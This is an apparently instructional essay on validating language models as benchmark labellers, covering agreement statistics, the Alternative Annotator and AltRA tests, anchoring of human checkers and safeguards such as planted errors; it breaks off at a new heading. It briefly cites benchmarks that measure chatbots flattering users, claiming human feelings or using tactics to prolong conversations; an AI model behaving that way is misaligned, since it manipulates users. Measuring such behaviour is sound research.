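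In the pilot with rare violations, a person and the model independently labelled 200 randomly chosen replies, with none left out. Both chose "violates" for 5, the person alone for 15, the model alone for 25 and neither for 155. Kappa was 0.09, with a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.25. Agreement was 0.89 on "complies" and 0.20 on "violates".

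## Deciding whether the model may label, and running the first pass

The company can't tell from a kappa of 0.09 whether to reject the model, because only one person labelled the pilot. The model may be a poor labeller, or the policy may be so vague that two careful people would agree no better with each other.

### Comparing the model with people

No fixed kappa threshold can determine whether a model is good enough to label, because people agree with each other much more on some tasks than on others. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on annotation tasks that people had already done. One task was to judge whether a variable's name suits the value it holds. People agreed with each other at an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52, and with the models at 0.49. A threshold of 0.6 would have rejected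 both the models and the people.

A builder therefore needs at least two people to label the same items as the model without seeing its labels. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming human feelings. Claude Opus 4.6 decides whether each reply breaks a given rule. To check its decisions, six people labelled 90 replies, with a pair judging each one. Kappa was 0.71 between the model and people and 0.76 between people. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

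That is the right comparison, but 90 replies are too few to measure the gap well. By the simple standard error, the human-human kappa could be from about 0.62 to 0.90. Kappa for the three pairs of people ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, and the model's kappa with individual annotators from 0.43 to 0.86. In a second check on 180 new replies, the gap was a little wider, at 0.65 against 0.73.

Even with a precise estimate, the builder would have to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Two statistical tests apply that limit and give a pass or a fail.

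### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that researchers have no established way to decide from an agreement score whether a model may label. Their test leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators about as well as that person does.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and the model all label the same 100 replies. The test first leaves out Chloe and, for each reply, counts how many of Ana's and Ben's labels match Chloe's and how many match the model's. Say Chloe has more matches on 12 replies, the model has more on 8, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as Chloe on 88% of replies, 4 points behind the 92% on which Chloe does at least as well as the model.

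A t-test then checks whether the model's true deficit is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The model doesn't beat Chloe with a margin of 10 points (p ≈ 0.09), but it does with a margin of 20 points (p < 0.001). The procedure repeats the t-test for Ana and Ben and corrects for running several related comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The margin accounts for a model's labels being cheaper than a person's. The recommended values are 10 points when the model would replace crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. These values make sense for a researcher on a budget, but they are less suitable for benchmarks because they allow the largest loss of quality on the items that need the most expertise. A benchmark builder who wants expert-quality reference labels should probably use a smaller margin and accept that fewer models will pass.

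Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items. They tried six models on ten datasets, and closed models such as GPT-4o passed the test on eight. The main practical difficulty is that each person needs to label enough items to be compared with the model separately. Crowd workers often label only a handful each, and many published datasets don't record who gave which label.

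### The AltRA-Test

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed that requirement. Their test needs at least three human labels on each item, but it doesn't matter who gave them. It works as follows:

1. Draw items at random from the labelled sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample.
2. For each drawn item, pick three of its human labels at random. Together these form the human panel.
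3. Make a copy of the panel in which the model's label replaces one of the three, again at random. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both panels.
5. Subtract the human panel's alpha from the mixed panel's, and add a margin equal to 10% of the human panel's disagreement, which is 1 minus its alpha.
6. Repeat a few hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

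The permitted drop in alpha from the human panel to the mixed panel shrinks as people agree more. It is 0.04 when the human panel's alpha is 0.60 and 0.01 when that alpha is 0.90.

These limits are stricter than they look because two of the three labels in a mixed panel still come from people, so alpha falls by only about two-thirds of the gap between human-model and human-human agreement. A permitted fall of 0.04 allows a gap of about 0.06. In EUDAIMONIA, human-human agreement was 0.76, and the permitted gap at that level would be about 0.036. The measured gap was 0.05, so Claude would probably have failed the test, although nobody could have run it with only two human labels per reply.

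#### Results

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which asks the model to reason before it answers, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. With the best of up to five prompting techniques for each model, 95 passed. Whether a combination passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt.

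The results also show why a fixed threshold doesn't work. On CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, the human panel's alpha was 0.72, and every model passed because the mixed panels scored between 0.77 and 0.79. On Flickr8k, a set of photo captions, the human panel's alpha was 0.87, so every model failed even though the best mixed panel reached 0.85.

Agreement with people is only a proxy for correctness, so Omar and colleagues also checked the test against known answers. CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, has both human labels and original reference labels, and the average person matches the reference labels 94% of the time. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, 9 were at least that accurate, and 8 of those passed the test. None of the other 36 passed. This is good evidence that the test works for recognising objects in photographs, but it applies less readily to policy violations, for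 which nobody has reference labels of that quality.

About 100 items are often enough. In simulations with four labels, models that were more accurate than people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. With two labels, they passed 82% of the time even with 200 items, because more of the agreement happens by chance and differences are harder to detect. The company also has two labels, so it should plan for more than 200 replies with three human labels on each.

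#### Limits

When people barely agree, the test's margin is so wide that a useless model can pass. In simulations where the human alpha was below 0.05, a model that labelled at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs. It never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is 0.2 or higher. If the company's people agree as poorly on rare violations as the person and the model did, the company should rewrite the policy before it tests any model.

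The test also can't detect errors that people and the model share, because these count as agreement. Omar and colleagues simulated a shared bias by giving each item one tempting wrong label, which people and the model chose in half of their errors. Models noisier than people still passed only 2% of the time. This result offers limited reassurance because the simulation doesn't cover items that most people get wrong, where agreement with people is misleading. On every simulated item, people were still most likely to choose the right label.

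Passing also means only that the model can stand in for one typical person. Many benchmarks use the majority label of three people, which is more accurate. In the invented example, one person gets 890 of the 1,000 labels right. The majority label of three equally accurate people would be right on about 948 if their errors were independent. A company that replaced all three with a model as good as one person would lose that gain.

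### Checking each label separately

A model can do well overall and still fail on one label. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to sort chatbot replies into six kinds. One is "safe help", in which the chatbot limits or declines the harmful part of a request and offers a safer alternative. A person labelled 105 replies blind, and the automated labels matched on 72 of them (kappa 0.56).

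| Person's label | Replies | Automated label matched |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarification | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Source isolation | 4 | 0 |
| All | 105 | 72 |

Nearly all the agreement is on compliance, refusal and clarification. The person labeled 27 cases as safe help, and the pipeline gave only 5 of them the same label. It labeled 15 of the others compliance, 6 refusal and 1 clarification. Anyone who used the pipeline's labels to study safe help would miss most of the cases.

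Gupta and Tanwisuth reread the disagreements and found that the guideline clearly supported the person on only 12 of the 22 safe-help replies. The "safe help" label was doubtful for another 7, which gave information without visibly declining anything. The last 3 were hard to decide without the original request, which neither the model nor the person had seen. Even if only the 12 clear cases count against the model, it found just 5 of 17 safe-help replies. The person had also misapplied "source isolation", which means treating instructions inside quoted text as mere text, on all four replies they gave that label. Only one person labeled the replies, so it is unknown whether two people would have agreed on safe help.

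Huang and colleagues had a second person label replies, and their results vary far more between rules than the pooled figures suggest. On whether a chatbot invents personal details about itself, Claude's kappa with people was 0.95, and the kappa between people was 0.90. On flattery, the values were 0.44 and 0.76. On speech that imitates human hesitation or slang, Claude agreed with people more than they agreed with each other (0.65 against 0.47). Each human-human value comes from only 20 replies, so small differences mean little, but the gap on flattery is large, and the two other models they tested did even worse on that rule.

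With results like these, a builder can decide separately for each label whether to use the model. Claude could label invented personal details while people label flattery. This requires enough test items for every label, which a random sample often won't contain. The company should add suspected violations and hard replies to its test and report each group separately from the random sample. In this invented example, the model is right on 94% of easy replies and 64% of hard ones, and a test made up mostly of easy replies would hide the difference.

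Pooled figures can also hide differences between groups of people. Four models passed the AltRA-Test on the pooled labels of DICES-350, a set of conversations that people from different backgrounds rated for safety. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx annotators.

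### Running the first pass

#### Guidelines and prompts

The model should work from the same guideline as the people, or the builder will mistake differences in instructions for differences in judgement. Ahmed and colleagues gave their models the original human instructions, plus a few worked examples, and changed the wording only to remove negations that models tended to misread.

Small differences in instructions are easy to introduce by accident. Gupta and Tanwisuth ran their model with three versions of a prompt that were meant to be equivalent, but one had a different rule for replies that refuse and then do what the user asked anyway. The person's instructions followed another version, so some disagreements with the model may have come from the rule. Some of the company's hard replies, like the one about scam emails, also refuse and then comply, so its guideline needs one explicit rule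 for them.

Once labelling starts, the prompt should stay the same. Míguez-Rego compares this with correcting the model as it labels. Corrections help with cases that nobody anticipated, but the model may overfit to the early ones, and its labels may become inconsistent as its instructions change. A fixed prompt is also easier for other researchers to reproduce. If an unexpected kind of reply turns up halfway through, it's safer to revise the prompt and relabel everything.

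#### A "cannot tell" option

A model that has to choose between "violates" and "complies" will pick one even when the reply doesn't contain enough information to decide, and its guess will look like any other label. An explicit "cannot tell" option lets the company send those replies to a person.

An option such as "unknown" or "other" needs its own definition. In a set of software warnings that Ahmed and colleagues used, "unknown" means specifically that someone deleted or changed the file, so nobody can confirm whether the warning was worth acting on. In EUDAIMONIA, the model that sorted queries by topic used "Other" both for topics outside the list and for queries too ambiguous to place. This keeps such queries out of the other categories, but readers can't tell the two kinds apart. The company would do better to separate replies that lack context, which it may be able to supply, from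 replies on which the policy is unclear, which people need to discuss.

#### Which errors to prefer

People can correct both missed violations and false alarms if they check every label. If they check only the replies that the model flags, they won't see the violations it misses, so the model should flag too many replies rather than too few.

Míguez-Rego chose a model on this basis to find uses of the Galician noun *pobo* that mean "village" rather than "people". The measure was F2, which combines recall (the share of real cases the model finds) with precision (the share of its finds that are real) and gives recall more weight. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, found every case in the 300-example test and scored 0.944. That implies a precision of about 77%, so a person would have to discard roughly one in four of its finds, which is little extra work in exchange for finding every case.

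#### Repeated runs and several models

A language model can give different labels to the same item on different runs. Running it several times and taking the majority label removes some of this random error, but not errors the model makes consistently.

The invented model is right on 192 of the 300 hard replies, or 64%. If its errors are purely random, so that each run has a 64% chance of being right on each hard reply, the majority of five runs would be right on about 225. If its errors are instead systematic, so that it gives each reply the same label every time, the majority would still be right on 192, however many runs there were.

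Repetition can even make a label less accurate. If the model gives a reply the wrong label 70% of the time, a single run has a 30% chance of being right, but the majority of five runs has only a 16% chance. More runs make the majority more likely to match the label the model usually gives, whether or not that label is correct.

Agreement between runs therefore shows only that the labels are consistent. Gupta and Tanwisuth used three prompt versions, which agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.75, well above the 0.56 between the final labels and the person's. The researchers note that the versions may share systematic errors. All three versions agreed on 80% of the replies that ended up as compliance but only 48% of those that ended up as safe help, so their disagreements gave the builder some warning that the safe help label was weak.

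Varying the prompt usually removes a little more error than repeating the same one, because some errors depend on the wording. In the AltRA-Test experiments, a majority vote over three prompting techniques passed in 83 of 201 combinations, compared with 71 for the default prompt. Adding different models removes errors that only one of them makes, though models can share errors too. Ahmed and colleagues found that models tend to agree with people on the tasks where they agree with each other. Comparing several models is therefore a cheap first check. If they disagree widely on the company's replies, it probably isn't worth paying three people to test the models yet.

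#### Recorded confidence

The builder should save every run's label, not just the majority, along with any measure of the model's confidence. Ahmed and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. On one task about summaries of computer code, they replaced one annotator's labels with the model's on half of that annotator's items, those on which the model was most confident. Agreement among the labellers didn't change significantly. This is weaker evidence than passing the AltRA-Test, because a small study can easily fail to detect a real loss. Still, it suggests that confidence can help to decide which items people should label.

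Confidence is least useful for finding systematic errors, because a model that consistently misapplies the policy may report high confidence in every wrong label. Before relying on confidence, the company should use its pilot to check whether the model makes fewer errors on the replies where its confidence is higher.

#### A fixed model version

Different models can apply the same guideline very differently. GPT-5.4 labelled 79.3% of replies as using tactics to prolong the conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 49.3% of the same replies that way. Huang and colleagues warn against comparing violation rates that come from different judges. The same problem can arise within a benchmark if the provider updates the model halfway through labelling, because the early and late labels would follow different standards.

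The builder should specify an exact model version, use it for the whole pass, and record the prompt, settings and dates. If that version becomes unavailable before the pass is complete, the builder has to put its replacement through the same test. The builder should also record failed outputs. Huang and colleagues couldn't parse the judge's output on 674 of 12,588 checks for four models they added later. They reran those checks with a different prompt, which therefore produced about 5% of the labels for these models.

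#### Separate items for tuning and testing

Most builders try several prompts before they settle on one. If they choose the prompt with the highest kappa on the pilot and then report that kappa, the figure will be too high, because the prompt scored highest partly by luck. In the balanced pilot, kappa was 0.60 with a standard error of 0.056. If the company tried five prompts that each had a true kappa of 0.60, and their results varied independently, the highest measured kappa would be about 0.67 on average. Prompts tested on the same replies tend to do well or badly together, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it would still make the model look better than it is.

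The rise from 71 to 95 passes in the AltRA-Test experiments is probably partly luck, because a combination counted among the 95 if any of its prompts passed, and each extra prompt gave an unsuitable model another chance. Tuning can also favour one model over others. Huang and colleagues revised their rules until Claude's decisions matched their own, and they acknowledge that other models may respond differently to the same wording. In the second check, Claude's pooled kappa with people was 0.65 and GPT-5.4's was 0.44, and some of that difference may come from the tuning.

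To test a prompt fairly, the company should split the human-labelled replies into two parts before anyone writes one. It can revise the prompt as often as it likes on the first part, then run the final version once on the second. Near-copies of a reply should stay in the same part, because a prompt tuned on one copy will do unusually well on another copy. If the model fails the test, the company can go back to tuning, but it will need newly labelled replies for the next test.

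## Having people check the labels

Suppose the labelling model passes its test and labels all 1,000 replies. In the invented example, 150 of those labels are wrong, and the company doesn't know which. How many of the errors people find depends partly on whether they can see the model's label while they decide. Someone who sees "complies" may only ask whether that label is reasonable, instead of weighing it against "violates" as they would have to if they labelled the reply blind. Wrong labels often look reasonable. Psychologists call this influence of a suggested answer anchoring.

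### Four ways to arrange the check

Checking is quickest when the checker sees the item and the model's label together and either accepts the label or changes it. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, tried this and blind labelling. They used DeepSeek-V3 to label Polish texts with any of 24 emotions and other qualities, such as "joyful" or "ironic", that applied. Two annotators first corrected the model's labels on 40 texts, and they agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. They went back to visible labels for the next 160 texts.

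Showing the annotators the model's labels was probably the wrong choice, because their job was to measure how well those labels matched human judgement, and seeing a label weakens that measurement. In the time they took to make 160 checks with the labels visible, they could have labelled about 107 texts blind. The small drop in agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from only two people.

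Blind labelling also creates more work, because somebody has to settle every item on which the person and the model differ. If they match on 80% of replies, as in the balanced pilot, the company will have about 200 to settle. Many builders therefore label only a sample blind, as Clavié and colleagues did for their music benchmark. Three people, one of them a music professional, listened to each piece in the sample and graded it without seeing Gemini's grade, then discussed their differences until they agreed. The quadratically weighted kappa between their final grades and Gemini's was 0.94.

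Because people graded without seeing Gemini's grades, they caught that it gave "partially relevant" too readily. A checker who saw that grade beside a piece might have let it stand, since a faint connection to the query is usually easy to find. The sample was large enough to reveal the problem but not to measure it precisely. The team chose 385 pairs because that is enough to estimate a single percentage to within 5 points, but they spread the pairs over four grades. People upheld 83% of the partial-relevance grades, but if each grade got about 96 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 91%.

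In a third arrangement, people label the items before seeing the model's answers. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) used this approach at the language-learning company Duolingo to label short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. One annotator per language labelled the sentences without seeing the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the annotator and the model disagreed, plus a random selection, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

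The later comparison is useful because people overlook things. In Duolingo's older data, which people had labeled in large batches, the labels that annotators applied were rarely wrong, but annotators often missed about half of the sentences that deserved a label. Gao and colleagues measured this on a set with an unusually high share of disputed sentences, so the older labels as a whole were probably better. The weakness of reviewing disagreements is that, when the choice is yes or no, every change to a disputed label makes it match the model's. If the annotator and the model made the same mistake, only the random selection could catch it.

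*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) followed the same order but protected the first judgement less. One annotator sorted 2,123 conversations between people and the companion chatbot Replika into nine categories, eight of them kinds of harm. Twenty models sorted the same conversations, and kappa between their most common answer and the annotator's label was 0.59. The annotator then reviewed the labels with the models' answers as a reference and decided the final version. The paper doesn't report how many labels changed, and it scores the same 20 models on the revised labels only. Publishing the first labels beside the revised ones would have taken almost no work and would have let readers see how much the scores depended on the revision.

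Finally, a builder can have people check only the doubtful items. Gao and colleagues favored such items when they chose sentences to relabel, taking about two on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the old label for every one on which it agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular, because they later tested Claude on the sentences it had helped select.

Having people label only the doubtful items can be very efficient. Suppose the company could identify exactly the 300 hard replies, had a person label those blind, and kept the model's labels on the rest. The person would get 75 of the hard replies wrong, and the model's 42 errors on easy replies would remain, for a total of 117 errors, compared with 110 if the person labeled all 1,000 replies blind. But no real measure of doubt separates hard replies from easy ones so cleanly, and nobody would review the easy replies, including the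 42 the model got wrong.

Langner and colleagues found that a blind label takes 1.5 times as long as a visible check. If that ratio holds here, the times for the 1,000 replies compare as follows, where one unit is the time for one visible check.

| Arrangement | Labelling time | Further work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a visible label | 1,000 | None | Anchoring |
| Label blind, then adjudicate | 1,500 | About 200 adjudications | Cost |
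| Label blind, then see the model's label | 1,500 | About 200 second looks | Revisions drift towards the model |
| Label only 300 doubtful replies, blind | 450 | None | Confident errors go unseen |

### How strongly a visible label pulls people

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured anchoring in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Workers decided which of 20 labels applied to each excerpt. One label, for example, applied if the speaker mentioned family and friends as a factor in a health decision. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

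The control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels, in different forms:

- a line of suggested tags below the excerpt
- the same line with a note that the tags came from AI
- options already highlighted in the answer form

The team also repeated the first of these with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4's labels on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

Without suggestions, a majority of workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on the form. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI still left the figure far above 40%. Highlighting particularly increased unanimity. All five workers chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when the form highlighted them, compared with 8% without suggestions.

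GPT-4's suggestions didn't appear to save the workers time, which is the usual reason for providing them. Workers averaged 54 seconds per annotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the comparison is a little unfair because the groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions felt more confident in their answers. They failed simple checks of understanding about as often as the control group, so they don't seem to have stopped reading.

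Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels to score GPT-4. Their measure was F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 when a model applies a label to exactly the right excerpts, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels people gave unaided and 0.79 against the labels people gave after seeing its suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same in both calculations. On the label for health education by community organisations, its F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen Llama's suggestions.

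Anchoring also changed what workers found in the conversations. Unaided workers identified 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's tags identified 19.

These results don't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The task is subjective, unaided workers often disagreed with one another, and GPT-4's suggestions may have included things they had missed. Crowdworkers may also be easier to influence than people who know the subject. But the experiment does show that taking a majority of five doesn't protect against anchoring, because people who see the same suggestion tend to shift their labels in the same direction.

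Experts are also influenced by a model's suggestions. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to assign 20 topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one transcript unaided and on another with GPT-4's suggestions. Average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.715 with them. One expert's kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.84, and another's only from 0.60 to 0.62. Each expert labelled different transcripts in the two conditions, so some of that difference comes from the texts, but every transcript also had a higher kappa when the expert who labelled it had suggestions.

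Unlike the crowdworkers, these experts became much faster, covering 225 words a minute instead of 96. This 133.5% increase was measured on only three of the four experts, because interruptions spoiled the fourth's timings. The time saved may depend on how much reading a suggestion lets people skip. Choi's experts were given hour-long interviews, while Schroeder's workers were given short excerpts and had to answer several questions about each.

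### Which errors people miss

To count mistakes, researchers need a task with right answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why. Each person checked ten tables, and the analysis covered the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

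Beck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of checker error. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong first-pass labels that the checker accepts, and the overcorrection rate is the share of correct ones that the checker rejects.

People caught 82% of errors in which a digit was wrong and about 77% of errors in which the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although every screen showed a summary of the rules. Only 21% of people accepted one correct figure, which looked wrong to anybody who didn't know the rule that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways.

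This is bad news for the company, because a model that mislabels a reply has usually misapplied the policy, and that is closer to a rule error than to a mistyped digit. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much of the problem is anchoring. Some people would presumably have got the rule-based cases wrong on their own. The cause makes little difference to the benchmark, because the wrong label stays either way.

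#### Attitudes, pay and effort

About 1,200 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts. They rejected more correct figures but accepted fewer wrong ones, and the second effect was larger. The difference in accuracy remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the enthusiasts. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, so they may be poor checkers of their own systems.

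Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the others. A larger bonus that more people could win might work, though extra motivation doesn't help someone who misunderstands a rule. People whose first three suggested figures were wrong were about as trusting afterwards as people whose first three were right.

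The researchers also varied the work that a rejection involved. Half the participants could reject a figure by marking it as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. In the simple comparison, people who had to enter a value accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028). In the regression, which included the controls, they again rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones, but accuracy did not differ. The extra work made people more likely to accept the model's suggestions, so a larger share of the remaining errors were the model's own.

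### Evidence that checkers stay critical

Not every study has found that people defer to suggestions. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 students to label tweets about pandemic measures as supportive, opposed, neutral or unrelated. A third of the students worked without suggestions. The rest saw suggestions from a small language model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts.

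One group of students accepted 73% of the suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and the other accepted 68% and then 69%, so their trust didn't grow. They were good at spotting one typical mistake, in which the model treated a tweet as a comment on government measures because it contained a word like "measures". One such tweet was about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit.

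Students with suggestions also did better on 60 tweets with expert labels, with accuracy of 91% in one group and 83% in the other, against 71% for students working alone. But the suggestions on those tweets were right 97% and 94% of the time, probably because the model had trained on many of them, so a student who accepted every suggestion would have done very well. The test shows that good suggestions help untrained people, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of bad ones. The stable acceptance rates are better evidence that students judged the tweets independently, though they don't show how many wrong suggestions the students accepted.

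The same paper reviews older experiments in which a machine labelled the data first. Several found that this saved time, and those with expert annotators reported no measurable bias. In one from 2013, eight annotators with different levels of expertise corrected the output of a system trained on another kind of text. They improved considerably without picking up considerable bias.

There are reasons to give these findings less weight than the newer ones. Several of the studies had only a few annotators, so they could easily have missed a moderate bias. The review counts Fort and Sagot's tagging experiment among those without a clear bias, yet one of its two annotators began to copy an error the tagger often made. *Bias in the Loop* points out that some of the medical studies judged quality by how well annotators agreed, which anchoring can improve. The older results are still plausible for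 their own tasks, because an expert looking for drug names in a clinical note can usually see that a suggestion is wrong. A crowdworker deciding whether somebody sounds hopeful has much less evidence to check a suggestion against.

### How many errors remain

The two failure rates are enough to calculate how good the labels will be after a check. Let e be the share of first-pass labels that are wrong, u the undercorrection rate and o the overcorrection rate. The checker leaves a share e·u of all labels wrong by accepting the model's errors, and makes a further share (1 − e)·o wrong by changing labels that were right. So

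remaining error = e·u + (1 − e)·o

If there are more than two possible labels, a checker can replace one wrong label with another, and the remaining error will be higher than the formula gives. This can't happen with only two labels, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one.

In the invented example, e is 15%. Suppose the checker sees the model's labels and has an undercorrection rate of 40% and an overcorrection rate of 2%.

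| Model's label | Replies | Wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 150 | 60 |
| Right | 850 | 17 |
| All | 1,000 | 77 |

The check cuts the number of wrong labels from 150 to 77, which is also fewer than the 110 errors a person makes when labelling blind. A company that cared only about the number of errors should therefore show its checkers the model's labels. However, 60 of the 77 remaining errors are the model's own, and errors that come from one model don't affect all tested models equally. A blind labeller repeats the model's errors only where the two happen to make the same mistake.

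The 40% is also an average. If people miss errors of judgement more often than obvious slips, as the greenhouse gas experiment suggests, the remaining errors will be concentrated in the hard replies, where the company most needs reliable labels.

Asking checkers to be more suspicious may not reduce the total number of errors. Suppose a warning lowers undercorrection from 40% to 30% but raises overcorrection from 2% to 4%. The checker now leaves 45 of the model's errors instead of 60 but adds 34 new ones instead of 17, so the total rises from 77 to 79. Small changes in overcorrection matter because the model's right labels outnumber its wrong ones by almost six to one.

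#### When checking makes labels worse

A check helps only if it removes more errors than it adds. It removes e(1 − u) and adds (1 − e)·o, so it helps when

e(1 − u) > (1 − e)·o

which rearranges to

e > o / (o + 1 − u)

For the company's checker, the threshold is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.60), or about 3.2%. If a better model mislabeled only 20 of the 1,000 replies, the same checker would leave 8 of those errors and add about 20 new ones, raising the error rate from 2% to about 2.8%.

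On the 60 tweets with expert labels, the German students' final labels were less accurate than the suggestions in both groups. The final labels were 91% accurate in one group, where the suggestions were 97% accurate, and 83% in the other, where the suggestions were 94% accurate.

Checking by the crowdworkers who reviewed greenhouse gas figures would make labels worse even at much higher initial error rates. If each of the four wrong figures had a different kind of error (digit, year, category or rule), the published percentages imply that the crowdworkers accepted about a third of the wrong figures and rejected about a third of the right ones. At those rates, checking would make labels worse unless more than a third of them were wrong to begin with. Most of the wrongful rejections were of the confusing electricity figure, so this threshold would be far lower on ordinary tables, but benchmarks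 often include confusing items on purpose.

The threshold also means that a checking team can start to make the labels worse overall without getting worse at checking. As labelling models improve, e falls while u and o may stay the same. At some point the builder needs to find checkers with more expertise or have the current ones check only some of the labels.

### Agreement measured after people have seen the label

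Kappa between a model and people who have seen its labels is too high to be evidence that the model labels well. In the balanced pilot, where the person labelled blind, agreement was 80% and kappa was 0.60. In the visible check, the checker changed 90 wrong labels and 17 right ones, so the final labels match the model's on 893 of the 1,000 replies. If the two labels are about equally common, kappa between the model's labels and the final ones is about 0.79. The model is right on 85% of replies in both cases, so the higher kappa comes from the checker's tendency to accept the model's labels.

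A checker who accepts every label the model suggests has a kappa of 1 with the model. Two such checkers also have a kappa of 1 with each other, so agreement between people is no more reliable as evidence when both have seen the same suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues warn about this problem.

Part of the rise can be a real improvement. A visible label may stop a tired person from missing an obvious violation, and in the example the checked labels are more accurate than the blind ones. But kappa can't show whether a suggestion prevented a slip or concealed an error. Langner and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 agreed with each annotator slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other (0.82 and 0.80 against 0.79, for agreement on the labels that apply). The annotators worked mostly with the model's labels in front of them, so this is roughly what anchoring would produce. The result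 would be impressive if they had checked the labels blind.

### Safeguards

The most useful precaution is to hide the model's label on a random part of the set. The company could hide it on 200 of the 1,000 replies and show it on the other 800, with the same people working on both. If labelling a reply takes 1.5 times as long when the model's label is hidden, this adds only about 10% to the labelling time. In the example, people would match the model on about 80% of the replies with hidden labels and 89% of those with visible ones. The gap of 9 points would have a margin of error of about 6, so the company could be fairly sure that the visible labels were influencing people.

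The gap alone doesn't show whether the influence is harmful, so an expert has to settle the 40 or so blind replies on which the person and the model differ. If the model is usually right, its labels mainly help the checkers avoid slips. If the person is usually right, checkers who can see the model's labels are probably accepting errors they would have avoided on their own.

Planted errors measure undercorrection directly. *Bias in the Loop* proposes placing deliberately altered items throughout a task to see whether annotators notice them. The company could take pilot replies whose labels experts have already settled, show them with the wrong label, and count how many the checkers accept. It should also mix in settled replies with the right label to measure overcorrection, and restore the correct labels before release.

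The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. In the greenhouse gas experiment, a builder who planted only wrong digits would have measured an undercorrection rate of 18%, but the rate for rule errors was 69%. The best source is therefore the model's own mistakes in the pilot, given to people who haven't seen those replies before. At an error rate of 15%, a pilot of 200 would supply about 30 mistakes. If checkers accepted 12 of them, the true undercorrection rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 58%. A sample that small is enough to expose a careless check but not to calculate the remaining error precisely.

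Accepting a label should also take as much effort as rejecting it. A checker who can accept with one click but has to write a reason to reject has an incentive to accept. The company could ask for a short reason in both cases or in neither. When a correction takes real work, such as finding the right figure in a table, *Bias in the Loop* suggests that one group should judge whether labels are right and another correct the ones the first group rejects. The form also shouldn't have the model's label already selected, since Schroeder's crowdworkers agreed unanimously with GPT-4 most often when suggestions were highlighted.

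There is little evidence that making labels equally easy to accept and reject improves accuracy. In the one experiment that varied the effort, making rejection easier led to more corrections, but many of those were mistakes. The better argument for equal effort is that these extra mistakes come from the checkers and aren't all biased towards the labelling model, and a second person who labels the same replies blind has a good chance of catching them.

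## How labels that follow the model distort scores

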